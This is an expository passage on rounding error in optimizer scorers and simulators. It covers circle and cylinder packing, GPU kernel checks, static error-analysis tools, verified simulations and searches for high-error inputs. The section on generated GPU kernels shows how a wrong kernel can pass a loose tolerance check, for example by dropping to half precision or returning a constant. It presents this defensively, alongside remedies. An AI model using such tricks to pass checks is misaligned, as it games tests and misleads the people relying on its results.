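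Another problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the scorer added up the squared differences between each pair's distance and 2. When two axes are nearly parallel, the usual distance formula divides by a number close to zero, and cancellation makes the result inaccurate. The scorer therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100.

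For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total to about 10^-23, so no distance was wrong by more than a few times 10^-12. For eight, it could not get below 0.003. Each distance was then within 0.055 of 2, so a scorer with a tolerance of 0.06 would have accepted the result as eight touching cylinders. Almost any small tolerance would separate these two results, but nobody could have known this before running the search. Even a total of 10^-23 does not prove that an exact solution exists nearby, but other mathematicians had already proved the seven-cylinder case with long computer calculations.

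Some scorers in the paper avoid the difficulty by limiting what a candidate may contain. To count the cases where a point lies on a line, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the scorer could check each case exactly. This excludes some valid arrangements. In a problem about convex polygons formed by scattered points, they gave a candidate a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three points formed a triangle with too small an area. Without this rule, rounding errors could cause the scorer to place a point on the wrong side of a line.

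In that last problem the tolerance makes the check stricter, and the same approach works for circle packing. If the scorer requires a gap of 10^-12 between circles and at the edges, far more than the rounding error in a double-precision check, every packing it accepts is valid. This lowers the score by at most about 1.6 × 10^-11.

### Checking generated GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply matrices. When a language model writes kernels, a scorer can reward fast ones whose output agrees with that of a slower reference program on random inputs. The scorer needs a tolerance because a fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The invented examples below show two ways a wrong kernel can pass.

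One way to exploit a loose tolerance is to use fewer bits. Rounding to half precision changes a number in the normal range by at most about 0.05 per cent, and rounding to bfloat16 by at most about 0.4 per cent. If the tolerance is 1 per cent, a kernel can often convert single-precision data to either format and still pass. It then moves half as much data through memory, which makes it considerably faster for many tasks. This may be legitimate if users need only 1 per cent accuracy, but not if they asked for single precision.

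Small test inputs can hide rounding errors. In half precision, 1000.3 rounds to 1000.5 and 1000.1 rounds to 1000, so their difference comes out as 0.5 instead of 0.2. With inputs between 0 and 1, the error in a single subtraction stays below 0.001, so an absolute tolerance of 0.01 would never reveal it.

The second way is to skip the computation and return a constant, which works if every expected output is within the tolerance of that constant. Softmax, a standard operation in neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. For 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, every output is below 0.003, so a kernel that fills its output with zeros always passes with an absolute tolerance of 0.01. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a kernel that returns 0.5 without reading its input would pass too.

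Testers can set a better tolerance by measuring how much correct kernels err. They compute the reference in double precision, run several correct single-precision kernels that add in different orders, and record the largest error. A tolerance of ten times that error leaves room for other correct kernels. It should normally still reject kernels that compute in half precision, whose rounding errors are about 8,000 times larger than those of single precision.

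The scorer can also catch constant outputs by dividing the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the expected outputs. The best possible constant then has an error of exactly 1, whatever the scale of the outputs. The scorer should still check each element, because an average can hide a few badly wrong values.

Before the search starts, testers should submit some kernels that ought to fail: one that returns zeros, one that returns the average expected output, and a copy of the reference in half precision. If any of them passes, either the tolerance or the inputs need to change.

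### Searching fast, repairing and re-scoring exactly

Exact arithmetic is too slow for many searches, and strict constraints can make progress harder. A practical compromise is to search with a fast floating-point scorer, repair the best candidates so they satisfy every constraint strictly, and rescore them in exact arithmetic.

For circle packing, the simplest repair reduces all radii equally. If the largest overlap between two circles is p and the furthest that any circle sticks out of the square is w, reducing every radius by the larger of p/2 and w fixes both. A better repair keeps the centres fixed and recalculates the radii. The constraints are then linear in the radii, so a linear-programming solver can find the radii with the largest valid sum. These solvers also have tolerances, so the result may still need a very small reduction.

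The repair can change the ranking, so repairing only the winner isn't safe. If the repair never raises a score and never lowers one by more than B, a candidate that scored more than B below the leader cannot overtake it, but any other candidate might. For 26 circles and reductions of at most 10^-6 per circle, B is 2.6 × 10^-5, and the search should keep every candidate within B of the best score.

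Exact re-scoring is easy for this problem. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and Python's Fraction type can convert it without error. The test for overlap needs no square root if it compares squares:

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

Checking a circle packing for overlaps takes only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so rational arithmetic gives an exact answer. A packing of 26 circles has 325 pairs to test, which takes a fraction of a second. A floating-point check with zero tolerance still rounds, and it can accept an overlap of around 10^-17.

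The exact check should run on the file that others will use. Rounding the coordinates to eight decimal places for publication can move each by up to 5 × 10^-9, enough to make touching circles overlap. Seventeen significant digits are enough to recover any double-precision number exactly.

Many scores involve logarithms or other functions whose values are not fractions. For these, the scorer can use interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each result, and count only the less favourable limit.

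*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) follows this pattern. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations for large n, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. Earlier researchers had proved that any solution to a certain optimization problem gives an upper bound on ω if it satisfies every constraint exactly, so a solution that violates one by even 10^-12 does not prove a bound.

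The search ran in floating point on graphics processors, with almost 7 million parameters. Dupont and colleagues then rounded the solution to fractions and recomputed everything else exactly from those fractions. They replaced each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, choosing the side that could not make a violated constraint appear satisfied. This gave the bound ω < 2.371177, down from 2.371339. When the paper appeared, they had not yet released the solution or the verification code, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

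Their method also handles one kind of approximation in a way the optimizer can't exploit. The bound depends on the maximum entropy (a measure of spread) of certain probability distributions, and the program can only approximate that maximum. Each approximate answer comes with a number ε that measures how far it is from satisfying the conditions for an exact maximum. Dupont and colleagues prove that the true maximum is at most 2ε higher than the computed entropy, so they add 2ε to the computed value, which can only weaken the bound on ω. A less accurate approximation therefore gives a worse score, whereas in the circle-packing scorer a larger overlap gives a better one.

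Repair works best when the constraints are inequalities, because lowering the score slightly can be enough to satisfy them. The touching cylinders can't be adjusted in this way, since their distances must equal exactly 2, and rounding the coordinates to fractions would usually break the contacts. Someone has to prove that an exact solution exists close to the numerical one. Without such a proof, the result should be reported with the size of its remaining error, and not as a solution.

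## Bounding rounding error by static analysis

Given a formula, the number format and a range for each input, an analysis tool can derive a static bound on the rounding error without running the program. The computed result never differs from the exact one by more than this bound for any inputs in those ranges. Unlike measured errors or the probabilistic bounds of Tao and colleagues, a static bound still holds when an optimizer chooses the inputs. The program should enforce the ranges itself, because the bound doesn't cover inputs outside them.

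B bounds the difference between the computed result and the formula's value in exact arithmetic. It does not cover errors from a wrong formula or too long a time step, which can be much larger. The bound also applies only to the operations the tool analysed, in the same order, so a compiler that fuses or reorders them can invalidate it.

### From intervals to Taylor forms

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If x is between 2 and 4 and v is between −2 and 2, then x + v is between 0 and 6. The tool rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so its own rounding can't make the result too narrow. But interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent, which can make the range too wide. For x between 2 and 4, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. Rewriting the formula can narrow the range. *Satire* (Tirpankar,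 Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of x × x × x for x between −1 and 5. Multiplying the intervals one at a time gives −25 to 125, but a dedicated cube function gives the correct range, −1 to 125.

Affine arithmetic also keeps track of linear relationships. It writes x as 3 + n, where n is an unknown between −1 and 1, so x − x is exactly 0. It can be less precise for products. The square of x is 9 + 6n + n², but an affine form can't include n², so the tool replaces it with a new, independent unknown between 0 and 1. The resulting range is 3 to 16, whereas interval arithmetic gives the correct 4 to 16. This loss hardly matters for products of rounding errors, which are very small. *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2017) explains that the tool Rosa therefore uses affine arithmetic for errors and computes the ranges of values separately.

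A symbolic Taylor form keeps the whole formula. The tool attaches an unknown relative error e to each operation, as in the standard model, and expands the result around zero error:

computed result = f(x) + s₁(x)e₁ + s₂(x)e₂ + ... + R

Here f(x) is the exact result, and each s is a derivative that measures how strongly one rounding error affects the output. R contains the products of two or more errors and, in Tao and colleagues' version, the even smaller underflow terms. Subtracting the exact result now cancels f(x) algebraically, before the tool substitutes any ranges. The tool then finds the largest value of |s₁| + |s₂| + ... over the input ranges and multiplies it by 2^-24 for single precision. FPTaylor, which introduced this method, uses branch and bound. It divides the input ranges into boxes, bounds the sum in each box with interval arithmetic, and subdivides only the boxes that could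 still contain the maximum.

Abstract interpretation is usually less precise than a Taylor form, but it covers whole programs with loops and branches. For each point in the program, the tool computes a simple description, such as a set of intervals, that covers every state the program could reach there. For a loop, it looks for a set of states that the program stays within after another pass. Suppose a smoothing filter repeats x = 0.9x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and x starting at 0. If x is between −10.1 and 10.1 before a pass, it is between −10.09 and 10.09 afterwards, before rounding. The 0.01 margin is far larger than the rounding error, so x stays between −10.1 and 10.1 for any number of passes.

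### One step of an oscillator

Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, use one time step of a mass on a spring as their running example. The new position is

x + h(v + (h/2)(3 − x)),

where x is the old position, v is the velocity and h = 1/32 is the time step. The calculation is in single precision, with x between 2 and 4 and v between −2 and 2.

The crudest method is to bound the exact and computed results by intervals and subtract one interval from the other. The term 3 − x is between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by h/2 = 1/64 gives at most 0.016 in magnitude. Adding v gives at most 2.016 in magnitude, multiplying by 1/32 gives at most 0.063, and adding x gives a new position between 1.937 and 4.063. The computed position has almost the same range, so subtracting the intervals gives a useless error bound of −2.126 to 2.126.

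The Taylor form starts by asking which operations round at all. The subtraction 3 − x is exact, because neither number is more than twice the other. Multiplying by 1/64 or 1/32 changes only the exponent, unless the result underflows. That leaves two additions, with relative errors e₁ and e₂, so the computed position is

(x + h(v + (h/2)(3 − x))(1 + e₁))(1 + e₂).

Subtracting the exact formula cancels x and every other term without an error. The remaining terms are e₂ times the new position and e₁ times the change in position, plus a negligible product of the two errors. Their sum is at most about (4.063 + 0.063) × 2^-24, or 2.46 × 10^-7. Appel and Kellison proved a limit of 1/4,000,000, or 2.5 × 10^-7. The interval bound is more than eight million times larger.

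Intervals give a much tighter error bound if the tool tracks ranges and errors separately, as Rosa does. The first addition has an error of at most 2.016 × 2^-24, which the multiplication by 1/32 reduces to 3.8 × 10^-9. The second addition contributes at most 4.063 × 2^-24, so the total is again 2.46 × 10^-7. The failure therefore came from subtracting two wide ranges, which a tool can avoid without a Taylor form.

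Separate tracking still loses accuracy when one error reaches the result along two paths. If x has an error r from the previous step, that error contributes r directly and −r/2048 through the spring force, for a total of 2047r/2048. A tool that adds the magnitudes gets 2049r/2048 instead. The difference is almost nothing in a single step but can matter after thousands.

### What the tools accept and prove

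Some tools also produce a proof that a proof assistant, such as Coq, can check. Users then have to trust only the proof assistant, not the analysis tool. The last column of the table gives published examples, not hard limits.

| Tool | Accepted code | Output | Checkable proof | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuat | C programs, including loops | Ranges and errors, traced to source lines | No | 30 short benchmarks in a 2015 comparison |
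| Astrée | C programs for embedded control | Possible overflows, invalid operations and other faults | No | Flight-control software |
| Gappa | Formulas with explicit rounding | Range of a value or an error | Coq | Polynomial of degree 20 |
| FPTaylor | Formulas without branches | Error bound | HOL Light | About 200 operations |
| Daisy | Functions without branches | Error bound, floating or fixed point | Coq, HOL4 | Train controller with nine state updates |
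| PRECiSA | Functions with branches | Error formula and numerical bound | PVS | 48 operations |
| Satire | Formulas with branches, unrolled loops | Error bound and effect of unstable tests | No | 4.2 million operations |
| VCFloat2 | Formulas in Coq, which users can link to C code | Error bound | Coq | 36 operations with a useful bound |

Unlike the others, Astrée looks for faults such as overflow, taking rounding into account, and does not report how far a result is from the exact one. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) cites Patrick Cousot and colleagues' work of 2005, which used abstract interpretation to verify that flight-control software was free of floating-point faults. Such a guarantee would be more useful than an error bound for a scorer with a bug like the overflow in Feldt's landing simulator.

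Daisy leaves the proof to a separate checker, FloVer, which *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes. Daisy records the ranges and errors it claims in a certificate, and FloVer checks them inside the proof assistant. A bug in Daisy could prevent it from producing a valid certificate, but could not cause FloVer to prove a false bound.

None of these tools is always the most precise. In *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015), FPTaylor gave the tightest bounds on 24 of 30 benchmarks. Appel and Kellison compared four tools on 17 benchmarks, including these three in double precision:

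| Formula | Gappa | FPTaylor | PRECiSA | VCFloat2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kepler2 (36 operations) | 2.9 × 10^-12 | 2.0 × 10^-12 | 1.5 × 10^-12 | 6.2 × 10^-12 |
| t/(t + 1) | 1,000 | 5.8 × 10^-14 | 3.9 × 10^-15 | 4.4 × 10^-16 |
| jetEngine (48 operations) | 8.3 × 10^6 | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 1.6 × 10^-11 | 2,100 |

In the second formula, t ranges from 0 to 999. The result is always below 1, but interval division treats the two appearances of t as independent and so allows 999/1, which probably explains Gappa's bound of 1,000. A bound this bad is easy to recognise and only wastes time. If one tool returns an absurd bound, it makes sense to rewrite the formula or try another tool before blaming the code.

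Satire can handle large formulas because it computes how strongly each intermediate value affects the output in a single backward pass, as in backpropagation. The work therefore grows with the number of operations, not the number of paths through them. Satire also rewrites formulas so that each variable appears fewer times. On a benchmark with repeated divisions, this gave a bound of 5.0 × 10^-10, against 3.45 × 10^-5 from FPTaylor. For very large formulas, Satire can replace part of the calculation with a new variable that has its own range and error. This saves time but loses correlations, as plain intervals do. Analyzing its largest example, the multiplication of two 128 × 128 matrices, took 14 minutes without this shortcut.

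However, Satire's bounds are not strictly proofs, because it ignores subnormal numbers, overflow and second-order errors (products of two rounding errors). Tirpankar and colleagues justify the last omission by saying such errors are about as small as subnormal numbers, which are below 1.2 × 10^-38 in single precision. But the product of two relative errors can reach 2^-48, or 3.6 × 10^-15. An error of that size is still usually negligible, and sampling found no error above Satire's bounds. If an optimizer could produce huge or tiny intermediate values, the user needs a separate proof that these values stay in the normal range.

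### Unstable tests

An error bound for a formula does not cover a program that takes the wrong branch. Tirpankar and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0.1 and 5. The program returns 0.1x₁ if x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10 and 0.2x₂ otherwise. In single precision, rounding changes either result by at most about 6 × 10^-8. But the test is unstable, meaning that rounding can change its outcome when the sum of squares is extremely close to 10. The program then returns the result of the other formula, which may be completely different.

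Satire finds the inputs at risk by loosening both conditions to allow for rounding error. The region where the sum could be at most 10 then overlaps the region where it could be above 10 in a narrow band, and Satire searches that band for the largest difference between the branches. Higher precision narrows the band but does not reduce the jump in the output. Tirpankar and colleagues report a band 5.96 × 10^-6 wide in single precision and 1.0 × 10^-14 wide in double precision, with a jump of 0.99 in both the single- and mixed-precision versions.

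The figure of 0.99 is safe but too high. It is the largest difference between 0.1x₁ and 0.2x₂ over the whole input range, and it occurs at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, where the sum of squares is about 25. Where the sum is 10, the branches differ by at most 0.62.

Collision detection consists largely of such tests, which determine whether two shapes overlap, which faces are closest, and whether a contact sticks or slides. Random inputs rarely fall in the narrow bands, but the gap between a body at rest and the floor is close to zero in every step, so the contact test may stay near its threshold for the whole episode.

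The size of the jump depends on what the branches do. Suppose a ball falls at 1 m/s and bounces back at half that speed. If rounding makes the simulator miss the contact in one step, the velocity is wrong by 1.5 m/s. At 240 steps a second, the simulator detects the contact one step later, and the ball ends up about 6 mm from where it should be. But a box that lands on an edge may tip the other way, and then the two outcomes stay far apart. If the branch only switches on a spring force that starts at zero, there is almost no jump.

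Tirpankar and colleagues tested several geometric programs with 10 million random inputs each. For the squared distance between a point and a line segment, Satire's bound on the jump was 318, and the tests found a jump of 7.14. For a ray-tracing program, the bound was 87.7, and the tests found a jump of 0.00000003. The bounds may be loose, or the random tests may have missed the worst inputs, but we can't tell which from these figures alone.

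One remedy is to change the program. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) uses PRECiSA's error bounds to replace each condition with two stricter ones. The first holds only if the exact condition is certainly true, and the second only if it is certainly false. If neither holds, the program issues a warning instead of choosing a branch. This works well for a scorer, which can send doubtful candidates to an exact check. It is less practical inside a physics engine, where resting contacts would trigger warnings constantly.

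### Loops and iterative solvers

Tools that analyze formulas handle a loop by unrolling it, or writing out all its passes as one long formula. This requires a fixed number of passes, and the formula can become enormous. The bounds may also grow much faster than the actual errors.

The oscillator shows why. In a version with the spring's centre at 0, each step rotates both the point (position, velocity) and the accumulated error by about 1/32 radian around the origin, leaving the error's size almost unchanged. A tool that keeps a separate limit for each coordinate encloses the error in a square. The corners of the rotated square stick out of the original, so the tool has to enlarge the square by about 3 per cent in every step. After 1,000 steps, this multiplies the bound on the first error by more than 10 trillion, and the bound on the total error reaches tens of millions for a position that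 hardly exceeds 1. Enclosing the error in a disc avoids this enlargement because a disc keeps its shape when rotated.

Iterative solvers have the same problem but lack such a convenient shape. Tirpankar and colleagues applied Satire to 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which solves systems of linear equations, for a system with 27 unknowns. In single precision, the bound on the relative error of the solver's step size was 36 per cent in the first iteration, 429 per cent in the third and 968 per cent in the ninth. Switching about a sixth of the operations to double precision lowered the ninth-iteration bound only to 862 per cent. Bounds of several hundred per cent can't show that the solver works, but the real errors may be far smaller, because each percentage is the largest possible error divided by the smallest possible step.

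A solver that stops when its error estimate falls below a threshold also contains an unstable test, because rounding can cause an extra iteration. Running a fixed number of iterations avoids this. A check on the answer is often easier to analyse than the solver. For a system Ax = b, the check computes b − Ax, which takes few operations and has a tight static bound on its rounding error. If the result is small, x nearly satisfies the equations, however the solver found it, but x can still be inaccurate if A is close to singular.

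Rounding error is easier to bound for sums over an episode. Satire's bound for adding 1,024 numbers one after another in double precision was 2.91 × 10^-11. For adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, the bound was 5.68 × 10^-13, about 50 times smaller. A scorer that adds up rewards can use the second method with almost no extra work.

### Two verified simulations

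Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, verified a C program that simulates a vibrating string with fixed ends. The program divides the string into equal intervals and computes each point's next position from its last two positions and its neighbours' last positions. The proof covers the error from replacing the continuous string with a grid, the rounding error, and faults such as overflow or reading outside an array. Boldo and colleagues believed it was the first fully machine-checked proof of this kind of program.

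Boldo and colleagues annotated the program with the properties it should have, and the verification tool Frama-C turned these into theorems. Gappa and other automatic provers handled some of them, but people had to prove the harder ones in Coq. Existing tools based on abstract interpretation helped little with rounding. The program's numerical scheme doubles the latest position and subtracts the one before it, so errors from different steps partly cancel. A method that ignores this gives a bound that grows as fast as 2^k after k steps, or about 10^30 after 100 steps. Boldo and colleagues therefore worked out by hand how the errors propagate.

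*Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Kellison and Appel, 2022) verifies a C program that simulates the spring with its centre at 0 for 1,000 time steps of 1/32, about five full oscillations. One part of the proof shows that the C program performs exactly the operations of a floating-point model written in Coq. Another bounds the difference between that model and the same steps in exact arithmetic. A third bounds the difference between the exact steps and the true motion.

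The rounding error in one step is at most 1.399 × 10^-7, and a step can enlarge earlier errors by a factor of at most 1.0000039. Kellison and Appel obtained that factor by measuring position and velocity together, as with the disc above. The error bound for a step depends on limits on position and velocity, which in turn depend on the errors so far. To handle this circularity, they assumed that position and velocity both stay within 1.0041, derived the error bound, and then proved by induction that the assumption holds throughout.

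After 1,000 steps, rounding contributes at most 0.00014 to the error and the time-stepping method at most 0.0306. The total error is at most 0.0308, for an oscillation of amplitude 1. The bound for the time-stepping method is over 200 times the bound for rounding, so double precision would improve the guarantee very little, while a shorter time step would improve it a lot.

Both programs are much simpler than a physics engine. Kellison and Appel's has 21 lines of C, two state variables, one starting point and no contacts. Boldo and colleagues' program simulates a one-dimensional string with a constant wave speed. A physics engine adds three-dimensional rotations, many interacting bodies, iterative solvers and contact tests in every step. Kellison and Appel say that even handling a different equation or solver would take substantial effort.

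Better tools would not close the whole gap. If a one-micrometre difference can decide which way a robot falls, the worst-case error of an episode is as large as a fall, so nobody can prove a small bound on it. The oscillator and the string allow small bounds because neither amplifies errors much.

### Evolved functions with proved accuracy

Static analysis can also check the output of an optimizer. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to find short programs that approximate functions such as 2^x. The search measures accuracy only on a sample of inputs, so the paper also proves error bounds for the best programs on the whole interval from 0 to 1. A standard technique extends these programs to other inputs.

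For programs in exact arithmetic, the analysis used ordinary intervals. It bounded the slope to get an error bound for each subinterval, and halved any subinterval where that bound was too loose. A program with only 10 operations had a relative error below 5.4 × 10^-15.

This bound doesn't include rounding error. The program ends by squaring a number three times, which multiplies any relative error already in that number by eight. A first-order estimate for double precision gives a rounding error of up to about 2 × 10^-15, more than a third of the proved bound.

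For another program, which evolved to run fast in single precision, they proved that the error is at most 0.654 units in the last place, which here means 0.654 times the spacing just above 1. They describe the method as interval arithmetic adapted to floating-point numbers, but the proof has three parts. The first shows that, in exact arithmetic, 2^x differs from a polynomial of degree 20 by at most 10^-16. The second uses Gappa to show that evaluating the polynomial in a more precise format adds a rounding error of at most 10^-18. The third runs the evolved program on every single-precision number in the interval and shows that its results differ from the polynomial by at most 7.8 × 10^-8.

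Almost all of the final bound comes from that exhaustive run. Gappa made the reference polynomial trustworthy but did not analyse the evolved program. Testing every input is possible because the function takes only one, and the interval contains about 1.07 billion single-precision numbers. A function of two such inputs would need about 10^18 evaluations. The program's speed also depends on unusual compiler behaviour, so anyone using a different compiler should repeat the third part.

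### Where to use static analysis in a simulator

The calculations most worth analyzing are short, have known input ranges and no loops, and directly affect the score. Examples are the formula for a reward, the distance in a collision check, a limit on force, and the conversion of map coordinates to local ones. NASA's work on decoding aircraft positions concerns code of this kind. VCFloat2 took less than two minutes for each of Appel and Kellison's benchmarks, although writing the formulas and ranges takes longer. Comparing the error bound with the gaps between candidates' scores shows whether rounding in that formula could change the ranking.

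The update of a single body is also worth analysing if the program limits position and velocity. The error bound for one step then shows whether single precision is enough at the edge of the simulated world. Multiplying that bound by the number of steps gives a valid bound for the whole run only if a step doesn't enlarge earlier errors, which has to be shown separately.

For contact code, static analysis is most useful for finding where the unstable tests are and how large their jumps are. A developer can then change a branch so that its two sides agree at the threshold. For the contact solver, checking the answer works better than static analysis of rounding error. For a trained policy, neural network verifiers work better, though most of them assume exact arithmetic. For a whole program, abstract interpretation can rule out overflow and invalid operations even where no useful bound on the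 rounding error exists.

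## Searching for the inputs with the largest error

Static bounds can be far above any error that really occurs, so testers can also search for an input on which the program is badly wrong. This search is itself an optimizer that tries to maximize the error. If testers run it before training, they may find a fault before a search for high rewards does. Each input it finds is also a test case that a developer can replay step by step.

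### Choosing an objective

Let P be the program's result and R the result of a reference, usually the same calculation done with many more bits. The absolute error is |P − R| and the relative error is |P − R|/|R|. Dividing |P − R| by the spacing between floating-point numbers at R gives the error in units of that spacing. In double precision, one unit is a relative error between 1.1 × 10^-16 and 2.2 × 10^-16.

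Relative error can be misleading when R is close to zero. *Detecting Floating-Point Errors via Atomic Conditions* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) reports a library function that returned 1.1 × 10^-16 when the correct value was −3.7 × 10^-229. The relative error is 3 × 10^212, but the difference would affect few programs. To avoid searching for such cases, Chiang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues never divide the error by less than 0.001 in *Efficient Search for Inputs Causing High Floating-point Errors* (2014).

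For a scorer, signed error is more useful than absolute or relative error. It is P − R, where P is the computed score and R is the exact score. An optimizer compares scores by subtracting or ranking them, and only errors that raise its score help it.

### A formula that returns 0 instead of one half

Zou and colleagues use the function (1 − cos x)/x² as an example. It approaches 1/2 as x approaches 0, but a double-precision program returns a different value. The table assumes that the library rounds the cosine correctly.

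| x | Program's result | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.50000004 | 0.000008% |
| 10^-6 | 0.50004 | 0.009% |
| 10^-7 | 0.4996 | 0.08% |
| 2^-26 (about 1.49 × 10^-8) | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 1.1 × 10^-8 | 0.918 | 84% |
| 10^-8 | 0 | 100% |
| 10^-200 | NaN | Undefined |

At x = 10^-8, the cosine is 1 − 5 × 10^-17. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are 1.11 × 10^-16 apart, so the cosine rounds to 1 and the subtraction gives 0. The same happens for every smaller x. Below about 1.6 × 10^-162, x² also underflows to 0, and 0/0 is NaN.

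The errors are jagged because the computed value of 1 − cos x is always a whole number of spacings. Near x = 10^-7 it is about 45 spacings, and it jumps to the next whole number each time x grows by about 1.1 × 10^-9. The relative error is close to zero in the middle of each step and about 1.1 per cent at the edges. Powers of two fall in the middle of a step, so a tester who tried only the powers from 2^-20 down to 2^-26 would conclude that the program was accurate.

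Uniform sampling is unlikely to find this fault. Only one real number in 95 million between 0 and 1 is small enough to make the program return 0, so a million random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling uniformly over the whole double-precision range is even less likely to work, because half of all samples have the largest exponent and almost none are below 1.

If the tester instead picks a random exponent and then random significant bits, the function returns 0 for half of the samples between 0 and 1 and NaN for another 47 per cent. A search that starts at larger values and changes the exponent in small steps also reaches the failing inputs. Halving x roughly quadruples the largest nearby error, so a search that keeps the worst inputs moves steadily towards zero. Starting from x = 1/1,000, it reaches the failing inputs after about 17 halvings.

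### Halving ranges

Binary guided random testing, a method by Chiang and colleagues, starts with a range for each input. It splits the inputs at random into two groups and tries the four combinations in which each group uses either the upper or the lower halves of its ranges. It samples some input values from each combination, keeps the combination with the largest error, and repeats the process with those narrower ranges. It sometimes restarts from the full ranges to escape a local maximum.

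This works if large errors cluster. Chiang and colleagues compared two small input regions of a combustion routine with nine inputs. After ten samples in each, the largest error was 1.5 × 10^-5 in the first region and 2.0 × 10^-7 in the second, which was enough to show where the larger errors were. After a million samples, the largest errors were 4.3 × 10^-3 and 3.6 × 10^-7.

The benchmarks were single-precision programs for sums, Fourier transforms, matrix operations and the combustion routine, with reference results computed in 64 or 128 bits. The method found a larger error than unguided random testing in 45 of 48 experiments, and in 39 it found the largest error of the four methods compared. In one experiment with a sum of 2,048 numbers, an hour of unguided testing found a relative error of 0.11, and the guided search found a relative error of 44. The 48 experiments cover only eight programs,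 with different sizes, budgets and repeats, so they are weaker evidence than 48 separate programs would be.

### Evolving exponents

*A Genetic Algorithm for Detecting Significant Floating-Point Inaccuracies* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a function whose largest errors occur only in a narrow range of inputs. The single-precision function starts with y = 8,192, adds |x| to it 8,192 times, divides by 8,192 and returns (0.125 + |x|)/(y − 0.875), which is always 1 in exact arithmetic. The worst result is 1.0039, and errors of nearly that size occur only when |x| is between 0.0004874 and 0.0004883. The upper end of that interval is half the spacing between single-precision numbers at 8,192, and just below it all 8,192 additions are lost to absorption. Tests that aim to execute every line of code don't help find this interval, because any x executes every line.

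They then measured the error of four functions from the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used collection of numerical routines. In the worst case, at most 0.1 per cent of exponents gave errors within a factor of 100 of the largest, but at least 28 per cent of significands (the significant bits) did. Their genetic algorithm therefore evolves the exponent and picks new significant bits at random each time. It starts with 100 inputs, spread over all exponents but more densely around the middle. It then makes 100 mutations, each shifting the exponent of an input with a relatively large error.

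The algorithm found the largest error in 105 of 154 functions from the library, compared with 24 for a standard genetic algorithm and 11 for random search, with 200 runs per method. The other 14 were ties. The algorithm found relative errors above 0.1 per cent in 59 functions. In 18 of these, the error was more than ten times the library's own estimate, which suggests that the developers didn't expect it.

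Random search still works well when many inputs give large errors. For one Bessel function, about 7.5 per cent of random bit patterns give a relative error above 1, so 200 random tests are almost certain to find one.

### Condition numbers

Both methods need a reference result for every input they try. ATOMU, the tool that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches without one by using condition numbers. The condition number of a function f at x is

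|x f′(x)/f(x)|,

which is the factor by which f multiplies a small relative error in x. It is 1 for multiplication and division, and 1/2 for a square root. For a subtraction a − b, an error in b grows by a factor of |b/(a − b)|, which is enormous when a and b are nearly equal.

In the example at x = 10^-7, the computed cosine has a relative error of only 4 × 10^-18, but the subtraction has a condition number of 2 × 10^14. Multiplying the two gives the 0.08 per cent error in the final result.

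Near x = 0, the condition number of the whole function is close to 0 because (1 − cos x)/x² hardly changes. A search guided by that number would therefore avoid the region where the program fails. The program fails because of the formula it uses. The equivalent formula ½(sin(x/2)/(x/2))² has no subtraction and fails only at zero or right next to it.

ATOMU records the condition number of each operation as the program runs. It tries 100,000 random inputs and then, for each operation that could be unstable, mutates inputs 10,000 times to look for the one that gives the operation its largest condition number. It ranks the results by how few operations follow the unstable one, because with fewer later operations, the error is less likely to be reduced.

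Zou and colleagues tested ATOMU on 88 functions from the GNU library and checked the results with an independent high-precision library. ATOMU found relative errors above 0.1 per cent in 42 functions, and the top-ranked input was enough to expose the error in 31 of them. The search took 0.34 seconds per function on average, while DEMC, an earlier tool that uses high-precision results, took 586 seconds. On the 49 functions tested with both tools, ATOMU found large errors in 28 and DEMC in 20.

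A large condition number does not always mean a large error. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* (2025) gives the example of the logarithm, which has an infinite condition number at 1, although an input of exactly 1 has no error to amplify. Its debugger, ExplaniFloat, combines condition numbers with a more precise calculation of each intermediate value. *OFP-Repair* (2025) notes that subtracting two exact numbers likewise has no input error to amplify. OFP-Repair uses ATOMU to find large errors, then tries to repair them by rewriting the formula without using higher precision.

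A computation can also have a large error when its condition numbers are small. For example, a body 100 km from the origin can fail to move because each increment is too small to change its stored position. Every addition has condition numbers of at most about 1, but thousands of roundings in the same direction add up to a large error. Nothing in ATOMU's search steers it toward inputs that cause this.

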